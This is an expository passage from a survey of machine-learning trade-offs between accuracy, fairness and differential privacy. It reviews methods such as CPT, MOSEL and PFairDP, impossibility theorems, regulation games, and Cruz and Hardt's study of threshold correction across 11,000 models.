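Du and colleagues tested balancing on fairness directly, with classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their method, CPT, adapts MGDA to small batches, which may contain nobody from some groups. It averages each objective's gradient over recent steps and ignores the gradients of the smallest parameters. It also steers training towards a chosen ratio between the two losses. They trained models for six preferences with each method and measured hypervolume on new data. CPT scored 0.73, EPO 0.72, MGDA 0.63 and fixed weights 0.53.

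The results for accuracy and fairness were more mixed. The fairness gap is the sum of the differences between each group's true and false positive rates and the overall rates. Five of the six fixed weightings gave accuracies between 74.1% and 74.8% and gaps between 5.1 and 7.4. The sixth, which favoured fairness most, almost closed the gap, but its accuracy fell to 50.8%, about as good as guessing.

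Four of CPT's models fell in between, with gaps of about 2.5 to 3.5 and accuracies from 69.8% to 72.1%. Only CPT offered a usable model for a developer who wanted a gap of 3. If a gap of up to 5.5 was acceptable, fixed weights did better, reaching 74.2% accuracy compared with 72.5% for CPT. A bulge in the front could explain the sudden collapse, but a seventh weighting between the last two might also have produced a model in between.

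MGDA's result is another reason to be cautious about hypervolume, which Du and colleagues calculated from the losses. MGDA had a better hypervolume than fixed weights, yet all six of its models were less accurate and had larger gaps than the equally weighted model.

*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) switches between three ways of setting the weights. The first uses MGDA's weights, which make the combined gradient as short as possible. The second gives more weight to objectives that are improving slowly, and the third uses random weights when progress stalls. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, APFEx cut the equal opportunity gap from 28.9 to 4.2 points, while accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.0%.

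On the Adult data, with fairness measured on one protected attribute, both the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap fell to zero in all ten runs, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 76.1%. The classifier appears to have stopped identifying high earners rather than found a good trade-off, since predicting a low income for everyone would also leave no gaps, at about 75% accuracy. Mondal and colleagues did not include a tuned weighted sum in their comparisons, so these results cannot show that switching strategies works better than using a tuned weighted sum.

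*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports results more favourable to balancing in language models. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, a setting that Xin and colleagues left open. With two of three training algorithms, weights based on gradients gave better fronts on average than fixed weights. With the third, they improved conciseness and clarity. Kurin and colleagues found no such advantage on their robot tasks, which also used reinforcement learning.

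Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, reduce the computation needed for the search instead. Their method, MOSEL, is a form of Pareto-front learning that splits the network in two. The first part learns features that are useful for every preference, and the second adapts them to the preference vector. Both parts learn from the same gradient calculation, but the second has a lower learning rate so that the first can keep up with the second part's changes.

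The tests of MOSEL used three tabular datasets of personal data and one dataset of face images, and measured the trade-off between errors and the equal opportunity gap. The next table gives each method's hypervolume on new data as a share of the largest possible value. Threshold correction, the method of Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a classifier after it has been trained.

| Dataset | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, Chebyshev | COSMOS | Threshold correction |
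|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
| Credit default | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace (faces) | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

The Chebyshev version tests the argument about bulging fronts. It minimises the largest weighted distance between any loss and the best value that loss could reach alone, instead of adding up the losses. On the cosine problem, equal weights would lead it to the middle of the quarter circle, which no weighted sum can reach. If bulges were a serious obstacle on these datasets, this version should have done clearly better, but it scored lower on all three tables of personal data, and its lead on the face dataset is within the variation between runs.

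Celik and colleagues also trained networks on the celebrity faces. MGDA took three times as long as training with equal weights and produced one model, while MOSEL took about the same time as equal weights and learned a range of trade-offs. MOSEL's weighted-sum version uses random weights for each batch instead of balancing gradients, so its success supports a faster way to search over weighted sums. The fairness experiments did not include separately trained models with tuned weights, so they don't show how much quality the faster search gives up.

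## Private and fair models when builder and regulators want different things

The methods so far assume that one developer decides how much accuracy to give up for privacy or fairness. But often a company builds the model while regulators want it to be private and fair. Privacy and fairness also conflict, so a tighter limit on one can make the other harder to meet.

### Why private training costs small groups more

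Private training clips each person's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Suppose a batch contains 28 images of the digit 2 and two images of the digit 8. The model has seen few 8s and still gets them badly wrong, so each 8 has a gradient of length 12 and each 2 has a gradient of length 3. If the gradients for each digit all point in the same direction, they sum to a length of 84 for the 2s and 24 for the 8s. Clipping every gradient to length 1 reduces these totals to 28 and 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 is then about 3% of the total for the 2s but 40% of the total for the 8s.

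Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) report similar figures from an experiment in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each of the other digits. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. Together, at an ε of 6.2, they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s fell only to 98%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that unclipped gradients are large enough to overcome the noise, and that the model can still learn from clipped gradients when there is no noise. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget.

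They found a similar pattern in a gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, which lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. But the two groups' photographs came from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. Repeating the small group's records is not a simple remedy, because a record that appears ten times can have ten times the influence the privacy calculation allows.

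Fairness can also weaken privacy when a model memorises a small group's records. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) describes an experiment on law school admissions from *On the privacy risks of algorithmic fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2021). Tightening the limit on the equal opportunity gap made it easier for an attacker to tell which qualified members of the disadvantaged group were in the training data.

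### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, report that in some cases a classifier cannot both be differentially private and have exactly equal error rates across groups, even if the learner knows the whole population instead of a sample. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, restates their theorem for equal opportunity. If a learner satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and always produces a classifier with no equal opportunity gap, its classifiers can be no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

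Agarwal also found a mistake in the proof. It needs a population for which a certain classifier is unfair, but in the population it constructs, the classifier accepts every deserving person in both groups. Agarwal thinks the theorem is true anyway and proves a stronger version, which also covers demographic parity and approximate fairness:

1. When δ = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε. If the learner has some chance of producing a classifier from one dataset, it must also have some chance of producing it from a dataset that differs in one record, because e^ε times zero is still zero.
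2. Changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other. The learner therefore has some chance of producing that classifier from any data at all.
3. If the learner guarantees fairness, every classifier it can produce must be fair for every possible population.
4. Only a classifier that treats everyone the same passes this test. Suppose a classifier rejects someone in group 0 and accepts someone in group 1. It is unfair to a population made up of people like these two in which nearly everyone in group 0 deserves acceptance and nearly everyone in group 1 does not.

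The theorem therefore still applies to approximate fairness if the learner must guarantee it every time. Cummings and colleagues prove that a private learner can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability, which leaves a small chance of an unfair classifier. The first step of Agarwal's proof also fails with a small positive δ, because a result can then have a tiny probability on one dataset and zero probability on a neighbouring one. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) uses this to explain why two private algorithms by Jagielski and colleagues, which equalise error rates between groups, do not contradict the theorem. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) presents another algorithm, with theoretical guarantees for privacy, demographic parity and accuracy.

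*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, exact equal opportunity rules out any useful accuracy, even without a privacy requirement.

*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) proves a theorem that matters more in practice because it allows a positive δ. The theorem covers populations with many tiny subgroups, each of which may appear in the training data once or not at all. If a private learner with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 makes no mistakes on subgroups it has seen more than once, then for some such populations its overall error rate is at most 2.5%, but its error rate on the tiny subgroups is at least 50 percentage points higher. A model can learn about a subgroup with a single example only by relying on that person's record, and differential privacy limits that reliance. Sanyal and colleagues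 also show that fairness is possible under very strict privacy if the developer accepts lower overall accuracy.

### Searching for the three-way front with PFairDP

A lender can train many models to estimate how much privacy and fairness its own data allow, which it can't work out from these theorems. Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023) automate this in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning*. Their program, PFairDP, adjusts six settings: the amount of noise, the clipping bound, the number of epochs, the learning rate, the batch size, and how far to alter the data before training so that the two groups look more alike. After each training run, it records the model's accuracy, ε and demographic parity gap.

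Since every trial requires a full training run, PFairDP uses Bayesian optimisation to decide what to try next:

1. Train 16 models with random settings and record the results.
2. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that predicts the results of untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Find the settings with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, the score for a set of trade-offs described earlier.
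4. Train a model with those settings, add its results to the record and return to step 2.

Because step 3 uses an expected value, it sometimes favours risky settings. A one-in-five chance of adding 0.10 to the hypervolume has an expected gain of 0.02, which is more than a certain gain of 0.01.

Ficiu and colleagues ran 250 rounds on each of two datasets. One was the Adult census data, with sex as the group. The other was MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, in which the model predicts who will need care at least ten times and the groups are racial. They report two models for each:

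| Dataset | Accuracy | ε | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.75% | 0.390 | 5.2 points |
| Adult | 80.50% | 0.065 | 5.5 points |
| MEPS | 84.46% | 0.442 | 1.6 points |
| MEPS | 84.72% | 0.255 | 1.8 points |

On the Adult data, the second model is a quarter of a point less accurate and has a slightly larger gap, but its ε is one sixth as large. A developer who had set a limit of 0.4 in advance might have stopped at the first model and never learned that stronger privacy would barely change the accuracy or the gap.

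The MEPS accuracies are harder to judge. The published group statistics imply that about 25% of one racial group and 12% of the other need care that often, so a model that predicted low use for everyone would be between 75% and 88% accurate, with no gap.

On both datasets, PFairDP reached a higher hypervolume than 256 runs on a fixed grid of settings or 300 runs with random settings. It was already ahead after about 100 runs.

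PFairDP needs only a measurement of each objective at the end of each run, unlike gradient balancing, which works within a single run. It can therefore use the true parity gap instead of a surrogate, and it can reach parts of the Pareto front that a weighted sum would miss. But it needs hundreds of runs, and each has to finish before the program can choose the next. Pareto-front learning, by contrast, covers a range of trade-offs in one run.

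Training many models on the same people's records also uses more of the privacy budget, but each ε in the table covers only the run that produced that model. If all 266 runs had an ε of 0.065, simply adding them would give a total of about 17. Better accounting would lower this total, especially if the developer released only one model, but choosing among private models still uses some privacy budget.

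Altering the data beforehand can use more. In slides titled *Learning to Walk Impartially on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues present a theorem about a filter that enforces demographic parity on the data before private training. For two groups and a maximum gap of γ, the filter multiplies ε by

K = 2 + 2γ / (1 − γ), with the fraction rounded up to a whole number

For a gap of 5 points, K is 3, so an ε of 1 becomes 3. ε increases because one person's record can change what the filter does to other people's records. PFairDP alters data in a different way, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but its alterations also depend on the whole group.

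PFairDP's results complicate the claim that privacy harms fairness. When Ficiu and colleagues added only clipping and noise to a network trained on the Adult data, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.6%, but the parity gap also fell, from 18.0 to 13.9 points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had compared accuracy between groups instead. A model that has learned less may give people more similar scores, which narrows the parity gap even if the model makes more mistakes about a small group. Adding a fairness correction after training cut the gap to 2.7 points but lowered accuracy to 74.2%, slightly below the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone.

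### A game with one builder and two regulators

A front shows which combinations are possible, but a company may not choose the one that regulators want. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, model this choice as a game. The builder wants an accurate model. One regulator limits the demographic parity gap and the other limits ε. Each fines the builder in proportion to the violation:

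fine = C × max(0, measured value − limit)

The regulator chooses the rate C. The builder then tries to minimise

error + λ₁ × fairness fine + λ₂ × privacy fine

λ₁ and λ₂ convert each fine into an equivalent loss of accuracy. Only the builder knows their values, since it has no reason to reveal how much a fine would hurt it.

If the rate is too low, the builder can treat the fine as a business cost. Suppose that exceeding the privacy limit by 1 makes the model 2 points more accurate, and that λ₂ is 0.01, the value in the simulations. At a rate of C = 1, the fine is equivalent to losing 1 point of accuracy, so the builder breaks the limit and still gains a point overall. At C = 3, the fine is equivalent to losing 3 points, so the builder complies. A very high rate might lead the builder not to offer the model at all.

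To the builder, the fines resemble fixed penalties in a training loss. The regulators can treat C more like a multiplier and keep raising it as long as the builder breaks the limit. Yaghini and colleagues simulated this on photographs of faces, with a classifier that predicts gender and may decline to answer when an answer would widen the gap between racial groups. With both rates at 1, many games ended with a parity gap about 6 points over the limit. Raising both rates to 3 eliminated these violations but led to larger privacy violations, presumably because the builder sought accuracy by weakening privacy instead. Raising the privacy rate to 4.5 brought ε within its limit too.

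The players in these simulations share an estimate of the Pareto front, based on models trained before the game. They take turns adjusting the limits on the parity gap and ε. Each regulator can change only its own limit, while the builder can change both. On each turn, a player makes a small change that should improve its own result, according to the shared estimate. The program then trains a model with the new limits and updates the estimate.

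Without fines, the builder ended up breaking at least one limit in all four versions of the game. With fines, ε ended up 4.0 lower on average and the parity gap 2 points smaller when the regulators stated their limits before the builder chose a model rather than after. But the model was also 5 points less accurate, and the share of questions it answered was 5 points lower. The simulation kept ε between 1 and 10, so a difference of 4 is nearly half the range. Ignoring δ, that difference makes the cap on one person's influence about 55 times lower.

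This supports announcing limits before companies build their products, but the figure comes from one dataset and five sets of limits. Part of the advantage may also come from the simulation, because each step is about a third smaller than the one before, which makes it hard for later players to move far from the first player's choice.

### When the regulators' front is wrong

Real regulators would rarely have the builder's data. Yaghini and colleagues argue that regulators don't need it, because two large samples of the same kind of data should give similar fronts. To test this, they gave the regulators one set of face photographs, FairFace, and the builder another, UTKFace. The builder's model was about 2% more accurate than the regulators' own, but violations changed in similar ways on both datasets and generally stayed within the limits.

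One game in this test failed because the fairness regulator had set its limit close to the largest gap that FairFace models could show at the current ε. The regulator's own models never exceeded the limit, so it never issued a fine. Larger gaps were possible on UTKFace, and the builder kept relaxing its fairness setting.

The regulator could have avoided this by measuring the gap on the builder's actual model, using data from the people it would affect. Even so, Yaghini and colleagues found that fronts differ between tasks, and they warn that limits suited to classifying age may not suit classifying gender. The front would also differ if a company had better training methods than the regulators, even with identical data.

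### Why regulators need to see the training

Regulators can check fairness by measuring the builder's model, but they can't check differential privacy this way because it is a property of the training procedure. Private and ordinary training could produce the same final parameters. The guarantee also covers rare, worst-case leaks, and Yaghini and colleagues note that estimating it from samples is nearly impossible. In their game, the regulators have to infer the privacy parameter ε by training their own models, so the privacy fine is the least realistic part of the simulation.

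An auditor can attack the finished model with membership inference, which Strobel and Shokri use to measure leakage. A successful attack proves that the model leaks, but the model may still leak if the attack fails. Suppose half the records in a test come from the training data and an attacker classifies 60% of all the records correctly. Ignoring δ, this shows only that ε is at least ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. The true value could be 1 or 10, and a better attack might raise the lower bound.

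A privacy regulator would therefore do better to control the training. It could require a particular clipping bound and noise level, inspect the code, and check how many steps and runs the company did on the same records. A fairness regulator needs this access less because it can test the decisions directly.

### Whether causal models could ease the conflict

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue that many of these trade-offs are avoidable. They say each objective requires a model to stay stable under some change. Fairness requires this when a person's group changes, privacy when a record is removed, and robustness when the model is used in a new setting, such as another hospital. Ordinary methods suppress useful and harmful patterns together. A causal graph, which shows which variables affect which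 others, could let a developer remove only the harmful ones.

They illustrate this by predicting hospital readmission from 6,000 invented patient records. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, which they treat as legitimate, and through insurance type, which they treat as unfair. Each hospital's data also contains its own measurement errors. The causal model uses only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity. Averaged over five runs, it ranked first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A second method, which used partial causal knowledge and training data from several simulated hospitals, ranked first on robustness in an unseen hospital.

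Much of this success follows from the design, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They measured fairness by how much predictions change with insurance type, which the causal model never sees. They measured privacy by how well an attacker could infer insurance type, so a model that ignores it scores better on both measures. The causal model was also the only one to receive the hospital's identity directly, which may explain some of its accuracy.

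Real developers would also need a correct causal graph, or at least part of one, which the simulation supplied. Observational data cannot in general show which patterns are causal, and experts may draw the graph wrongly. Data from many different settings or from deliberate interventions can help, but such data is scarce and expensive, and training on data from several hospitals does not help if they all share the same misleading pattern. As evidence from outside the simulation, Binkyte and colleagues cite Tople and colleagues (2020), who found that causal models resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones and needed less noise for the same privacy.

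The simulation doesn't test the conflict between privacy and small groups, because its two age groups are equal in size and none of its models trains with clipped and noisy gradients. A causal graph might help a model ignore misleading features, but it wouldn't add examples to a group that has only 500.

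## Fairness trained in or added afterwards: a comparison of 11,000 models

Most of the fairness experiments so far compared training methods with each other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the usual argument for such methods, which is that they typically reach the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because they optimise both together. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that assumption on 11,000 models. They took the most accurate model for each task and set a separate decision threshold for each group. The result matched or beat every other model they had trained.

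### A threshold for each group

Threshold correction starts from a finished model that gives each applicant a score. The developer then chooses the thresholds using past applicants whose group and outcome are on record. Suppose a lender has 100 past applicants in each of two groups, and its model gives only three different scores:

| Score | Group 0: repaid | Group 0: defaulted | Group 1: repaid | Group 1: defaulted |
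|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 |

The scores are accurate for both groups. In each group, for example, 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 48 of the 60 good borrowers in group 0 (80%) but only 16 of the 40 in group 1 (40%). The equal opportunity gap is 40 percentage points, and 74% of the decisions are correct.

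If the lender lowers the threshold for group 1 to 0.3, it also approves the 40 people in that group who score 0.4. It now approves 32 of the 40 good borrowers, or 80%, and the gap is zero. Accuracy falls to 70%, because 24 of the 40 extra loans go to people who default.

Cruz and Hardt use a stricter criterion called equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The corrected lender fails it because it approves 30% of the defaulters in group 0 and 47% of those in group 1. No pair of fixed thresholds makes both rates equal across the groups here, except by approving everyone or no one.

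Hardt and colleagues avoid this by using random thresholds. In group 0, the lender approves a random two thirds of the people who score 0.8. In group 1, it approves everyone who scores 0.8 and a random third of those who score 0.4. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 20%. Accuracy drops to 67%, the highest possible under equalized odds for any rule that uses only these scores and groups. Two people with the same score in the same group can also get different decisions. A lender willing to accept a 17-point gap in false positive rates could keep the fixed thresholds and the 70% accuracy.

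### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had made threshold correction look worse than it is. One was that researchers usually used it to close the gap completely, then compared it with in-training methods that only narrowed the gap. As the example shows, closing the last few points of the gap can greatly reduce accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They define the gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

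The other mistake was to compare methods built on different models. A researcher who adds a fairness constraint to a strong model and corrects the thresholds of a weak one will credit the constraint with gains that come from the stronger model.

Their remedy, unprocessing, is to choose each group's threshold so that the model is as accurate as possible, with no limit on the gap. Suppose an ordinary model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and a fairness-trained model B is 79% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 81%, A has the better scores. One can then correct A to a gap of 5 points and check whether it is still at least 79% accurate.

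Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, meaning that 40% of the people who score 0.4 merit a positive decision in every group. Cruz and Hardt prove that with calibrated scores the same threshold is best for every group:

best threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The threshold is 0.5 when lending to a defaulter costs as much as refusing a good borrower. If it cost four times as much, the threshold would be 0.8 for both groups.

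### The 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested four ordinary kinds of model: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They combined these with five fairness methods, two that alter the data before training and three that act during training. Some combinations don't work, which left 16, and the four ordinary models on their own brought the total to 20. They trained 50 versions of each with random settings, or 1,000 models per dataset.

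Five of the six datasets come from the 2018 American Community Survey and have 600,000 to 2.3 million records each. The tasks are to predict income, employment, public health coverage, commuting time and changes of address. Cruz and Hardt ran all five tasks with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. The sixth dataset is MEPS, the medical survey that Ficiu and colleagues also used, with about 49,000 records. In total, the 11 comparisons covered 11,000 models and took 20,526 hours of processor time.

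Each comparison on the census data had four steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
2. Unprocess all of them on a separate 20% and pick the most accurate.
3. Correct that one model on the same 20%, for a range of permitted gaps in steps of one point.
4. Compare its corrected versions with the 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

In all 11 comparisons, the corrected versions matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. On the income data, the fairness-trained models had about the same accuracy and gap as the ordinary ones after unprocessing. This suggests that fairness training had mostly shifted the decisions, with little effect on the quality of the scores.

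Threshold correction was also fast, usually taking a few seconds to find the thresholds once the scores were available. Two of the three in-training methods took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary gradient boosting, while the third, FairGBM, added little time.

The experiments are good evidence for setting the level of fairness with thresholds, but they don't show that a developer can ignore fairness methods when looking for accurate scores. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model had been made using a fairness method, which Cruz and Hardt then undid by unprocessing. For employment and commuting time, the method removed correlations with race from the data before training, and for changes of address, it was applied during training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing that some fairness methods use may explain part of their accuracy.

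Some of the 11 comparisons also left little to correct. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two of them. The MEPS results have wide margins of error. Hardt helped invent threshold correction, although the code and the results for every model are public.

Liu and colleagues report a contrary result on the older Adult data. Their in-training method was 83.3% accurate with an equal opportunity gap of 2.3 points, while a correction applied after training to reduce that gap was 80.3% accurate with a gap of 2.1 points. Cruz and Hardt distrust this kind of comparison because the difference could come from better underlying scores. Unprocessing both models would help to settle this. In tests by Celik and colleagues, threshold correction was far behind on Adult but ahead on COMPAS and credit default.

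### Why correction can be optimal

Hardt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that threshold correction is optimal if the scores are optimal. Suppose each applicant's score is the true probability of repayment, given everything the lender knows. For any fair classifier, we can replace each application it receives with that of a random person with the same score and group. People with the same score and group are equally likely to repay, so the error rates in each group stay the same. The resulting rule depends only on score and group, and is as fair and accurate as the original.

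Real scores only estimate the ideal ones. Let d be the largest difference, among people with the same group and outcome, between the share above any threshold under the real scores and the share above it under the ideal ones. Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting the real scores instead of the ideal ones adds at most 2√2 × d to the loss. This bound is 2.8 percentage points of error if d is 1 point, but 28 points if d is 10, which is too loose to be useful. A lender can't calculate d, because it doesn't know the ideal scores. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient boosting probably comes close to the ideal scores on large tables of data, which would explain their results.

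### Counterexamples

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which correction after training fails badly. In one case, half of all loan applicants repay. Most people in group 1 repay, most in group 0 default, and a person's group matches the outcome 90% of the time. A second feature, such as a clean payment record, matches the outcome 80% of the time in both groups.

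The most accurate yes-or-no classifier approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, whatever their payment record, and is wrong 10% of the time. A correction that uses only these decisions and the groups has no way to distinguish between members of the same group. To equalise the error rates, it has to treat everyone alike, which makes it wrong half the time. A classifier trained under equalized odds could use the payment record alone and be wrong only 20% of the time.

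The failure disappears if the lender keeps the scores. In group 1, the probability of repayment is about 0.97 with a clean record and 0.69 without one. In group 0, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.03. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 approve exactly the people with clean records, which gives the same 20% error as the fair classifier.

Keeping the scores doesn't always help, however. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a model that can use only one feature. Training selects group membership, so the scores contain no information about payment records, and no threshold can recover it. They conclude that developers need to account for fairness during training. Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases did not arise in their data. The risk is greater for a lender that uses a very simple model.

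Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that under equalized odds the best in-training classifier is never worse than a correction of the best yes-or-no classifier. This is because such a correction is equivalent to in-training optimisation with extra constraints, which can't improve the best possible result. They also explain that this doesn't contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because that theorem concerns scores, which contain more information than yes-or-no decisions.

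The theorem by Tang and Zhang compares the best classifiers that exist, but training may not find them. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that no current algorithm has guarantees for the general problem of training a network under fairness constraints. It tests four algorithms on income data from about 18,000 people in Oklahoma, with a limit on the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. The table gives three results on new data, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the benchmark's measure of unequal true and false positive rates, where lower is better.

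| Training | Error rate | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 0.155 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.108 |
| Switching between loss and constraint | 21.2% | 0.168 |

The augmented Lagrangian method reduced the inequality by about 30% but raised the error rate by 1.4 points. The switching method was no fairer than ordinary training. The benchmark did not include threshold correction, so it can't show whether adjusting the ordinary network would have done as well. Threshold correction would be easy to add, since the data come from the same survey that Cruz and Hardt used.

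### Turning a penalty into a correction

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, blur the line between the two approaches. Their method leaves the original model alone and trains a small second model, whose output it adds to the original score:

fair score = original score + correction

The correction depends on the applicant's features, and training chooses it to minimise

difference between the new and original predictions + λ × fairness penalty

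The penalty can be any that a developer might have added to the original training loss. For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this objective differs from the in-training one only by a constant, so both give the same model for every λ. For linear regression, the reason is that if the original model has the lowest possible squared error on its training data, any other linear model's error is that minimum plus the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Staying close to the original predictions is then the same as keeping the error low.

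The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the experiments gave similar fronts for them too, even when the original model was a three-layer network and the correction was linear. On the Adult data, tracing a front took 85.4 minutes with one in-training method and 113.4 minutes with another. The corresponding corrections took 11.7 and 14.8 minutes, including the time to train the original model. To change the trade-off or the definition of fairness, a developer needs to retrain only the small correction.

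The method also did better than the in-training method when few records in the Adult data included the person's sex. The in-training method tended to overfit the fairness penalty to those few records, and the measures that prevented this also made its predictions worse. Training the two parts separately avoided this conflict.

Using both approaches in sequence seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models for fairness up to a set level and then corrected them. The combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

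### When correction widens the gap

A lender can still do harm by applying threshold correction carelessly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied one widely used correction tool to models in eight evaluations drawn from seven data sources. The tool narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. The next table gives four of the results.

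| Data | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (passing the bar) | Gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Logistic regression | 54.5 points | 71.4 points |
| Student mathematics | Random forest | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Agricultural loans | Gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

The failure on COMPAS comes from tiny groups. Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups, and the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap from 38.5 to 18.7 points and raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14.

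The remaining failure was the random forest on the student data. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records used to train the forest. The forest classified those records perfectly, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. With thresholds chosen on separate records, as in Cruz and Hardt's study, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

The failures on nearly fair models are less alarming than they appear, because there are only four such cases and the largest increase was about 2 points. Narla sensibly recommends measuring the gap before deciding whether to correct it.

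A fairness ratio alone does not show how much a correction changes a model's predictions. One model of consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by raising the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers default. The correction tool was also maximising balanced accuracy, which the original model was not, so the fairness constraint may not be the only cause of the increase.

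Narla compared corrected models only with uncorrected ones, so the study shows how to use correction well but not whether training for fairness would have worked better.

### Where the result stops

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and left images and text to future work. Their findings may not carry over, because in theory threshold correction is only as good as the scores it starts from. A neural network that classifies X-rays may produce scores much further from the ideal than gradient boosting does on a census table.

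Their experiments also used only one fairness criterion, equalized odds, but the optimality theorem covers any criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including demographic parity. Correction can also handle several criteria together. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a method that keeps several fairness gaps within 5 points at once on COMPAS and census income data, loosening the limits slightly where they can't all be met. These gaps were measured on the records used to fit the correction and may be wider on new ones.

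A more practical obstacle is having to know each applicant's group when making the decision. Ţifrea and colleagues point out that asking people for their ethnicity before scoring their credit is often not feasible. Their correction, like the income classifiers of Rivas and Frank, needs group membership only during training and uses other features afterwards. On the Adult data, the correction's output was strongly correlated with marital status and family relationship, even among people of the same sex.

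Thresholds also leave the scores themselves unchanged, so a model that small alterations can fool remains just as easy to fool.

### Why a threshold cannot make a model private

A threshold comes too late to limit one person's influence on training, as differential privacy requires. Suppose that removing one patient's record from the training data would lower another patient's score from 0.51 to 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the second patient gets a positive decision if the record is in the data and a negative one if it isn't. If training involves no randomness, the probabilities of a positive decision are 1 and 0, and the definition requires

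1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No value of ε can satisfy this unless δ is 1, which means no protection. Moving the threshold to 0.45 would protect this decision but expose others with scores close to 0.45. Ordinary training involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, but the amount isn't matched to the influence of a single record. Random thresholds don't solve the problem either, because people whose scores lie outside the random range still get the same answer every time.

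The reverse order works, so a hospital can train a model with clipped and noisy gradients and then set thresholds for fairness. The privacy guarantee still holds after any later step that doesn't use the private records again. Choosing thresholds normally does use private records, so the hospital would need to use public data or more of its privacy budget, as with Rizk's fairness gap.

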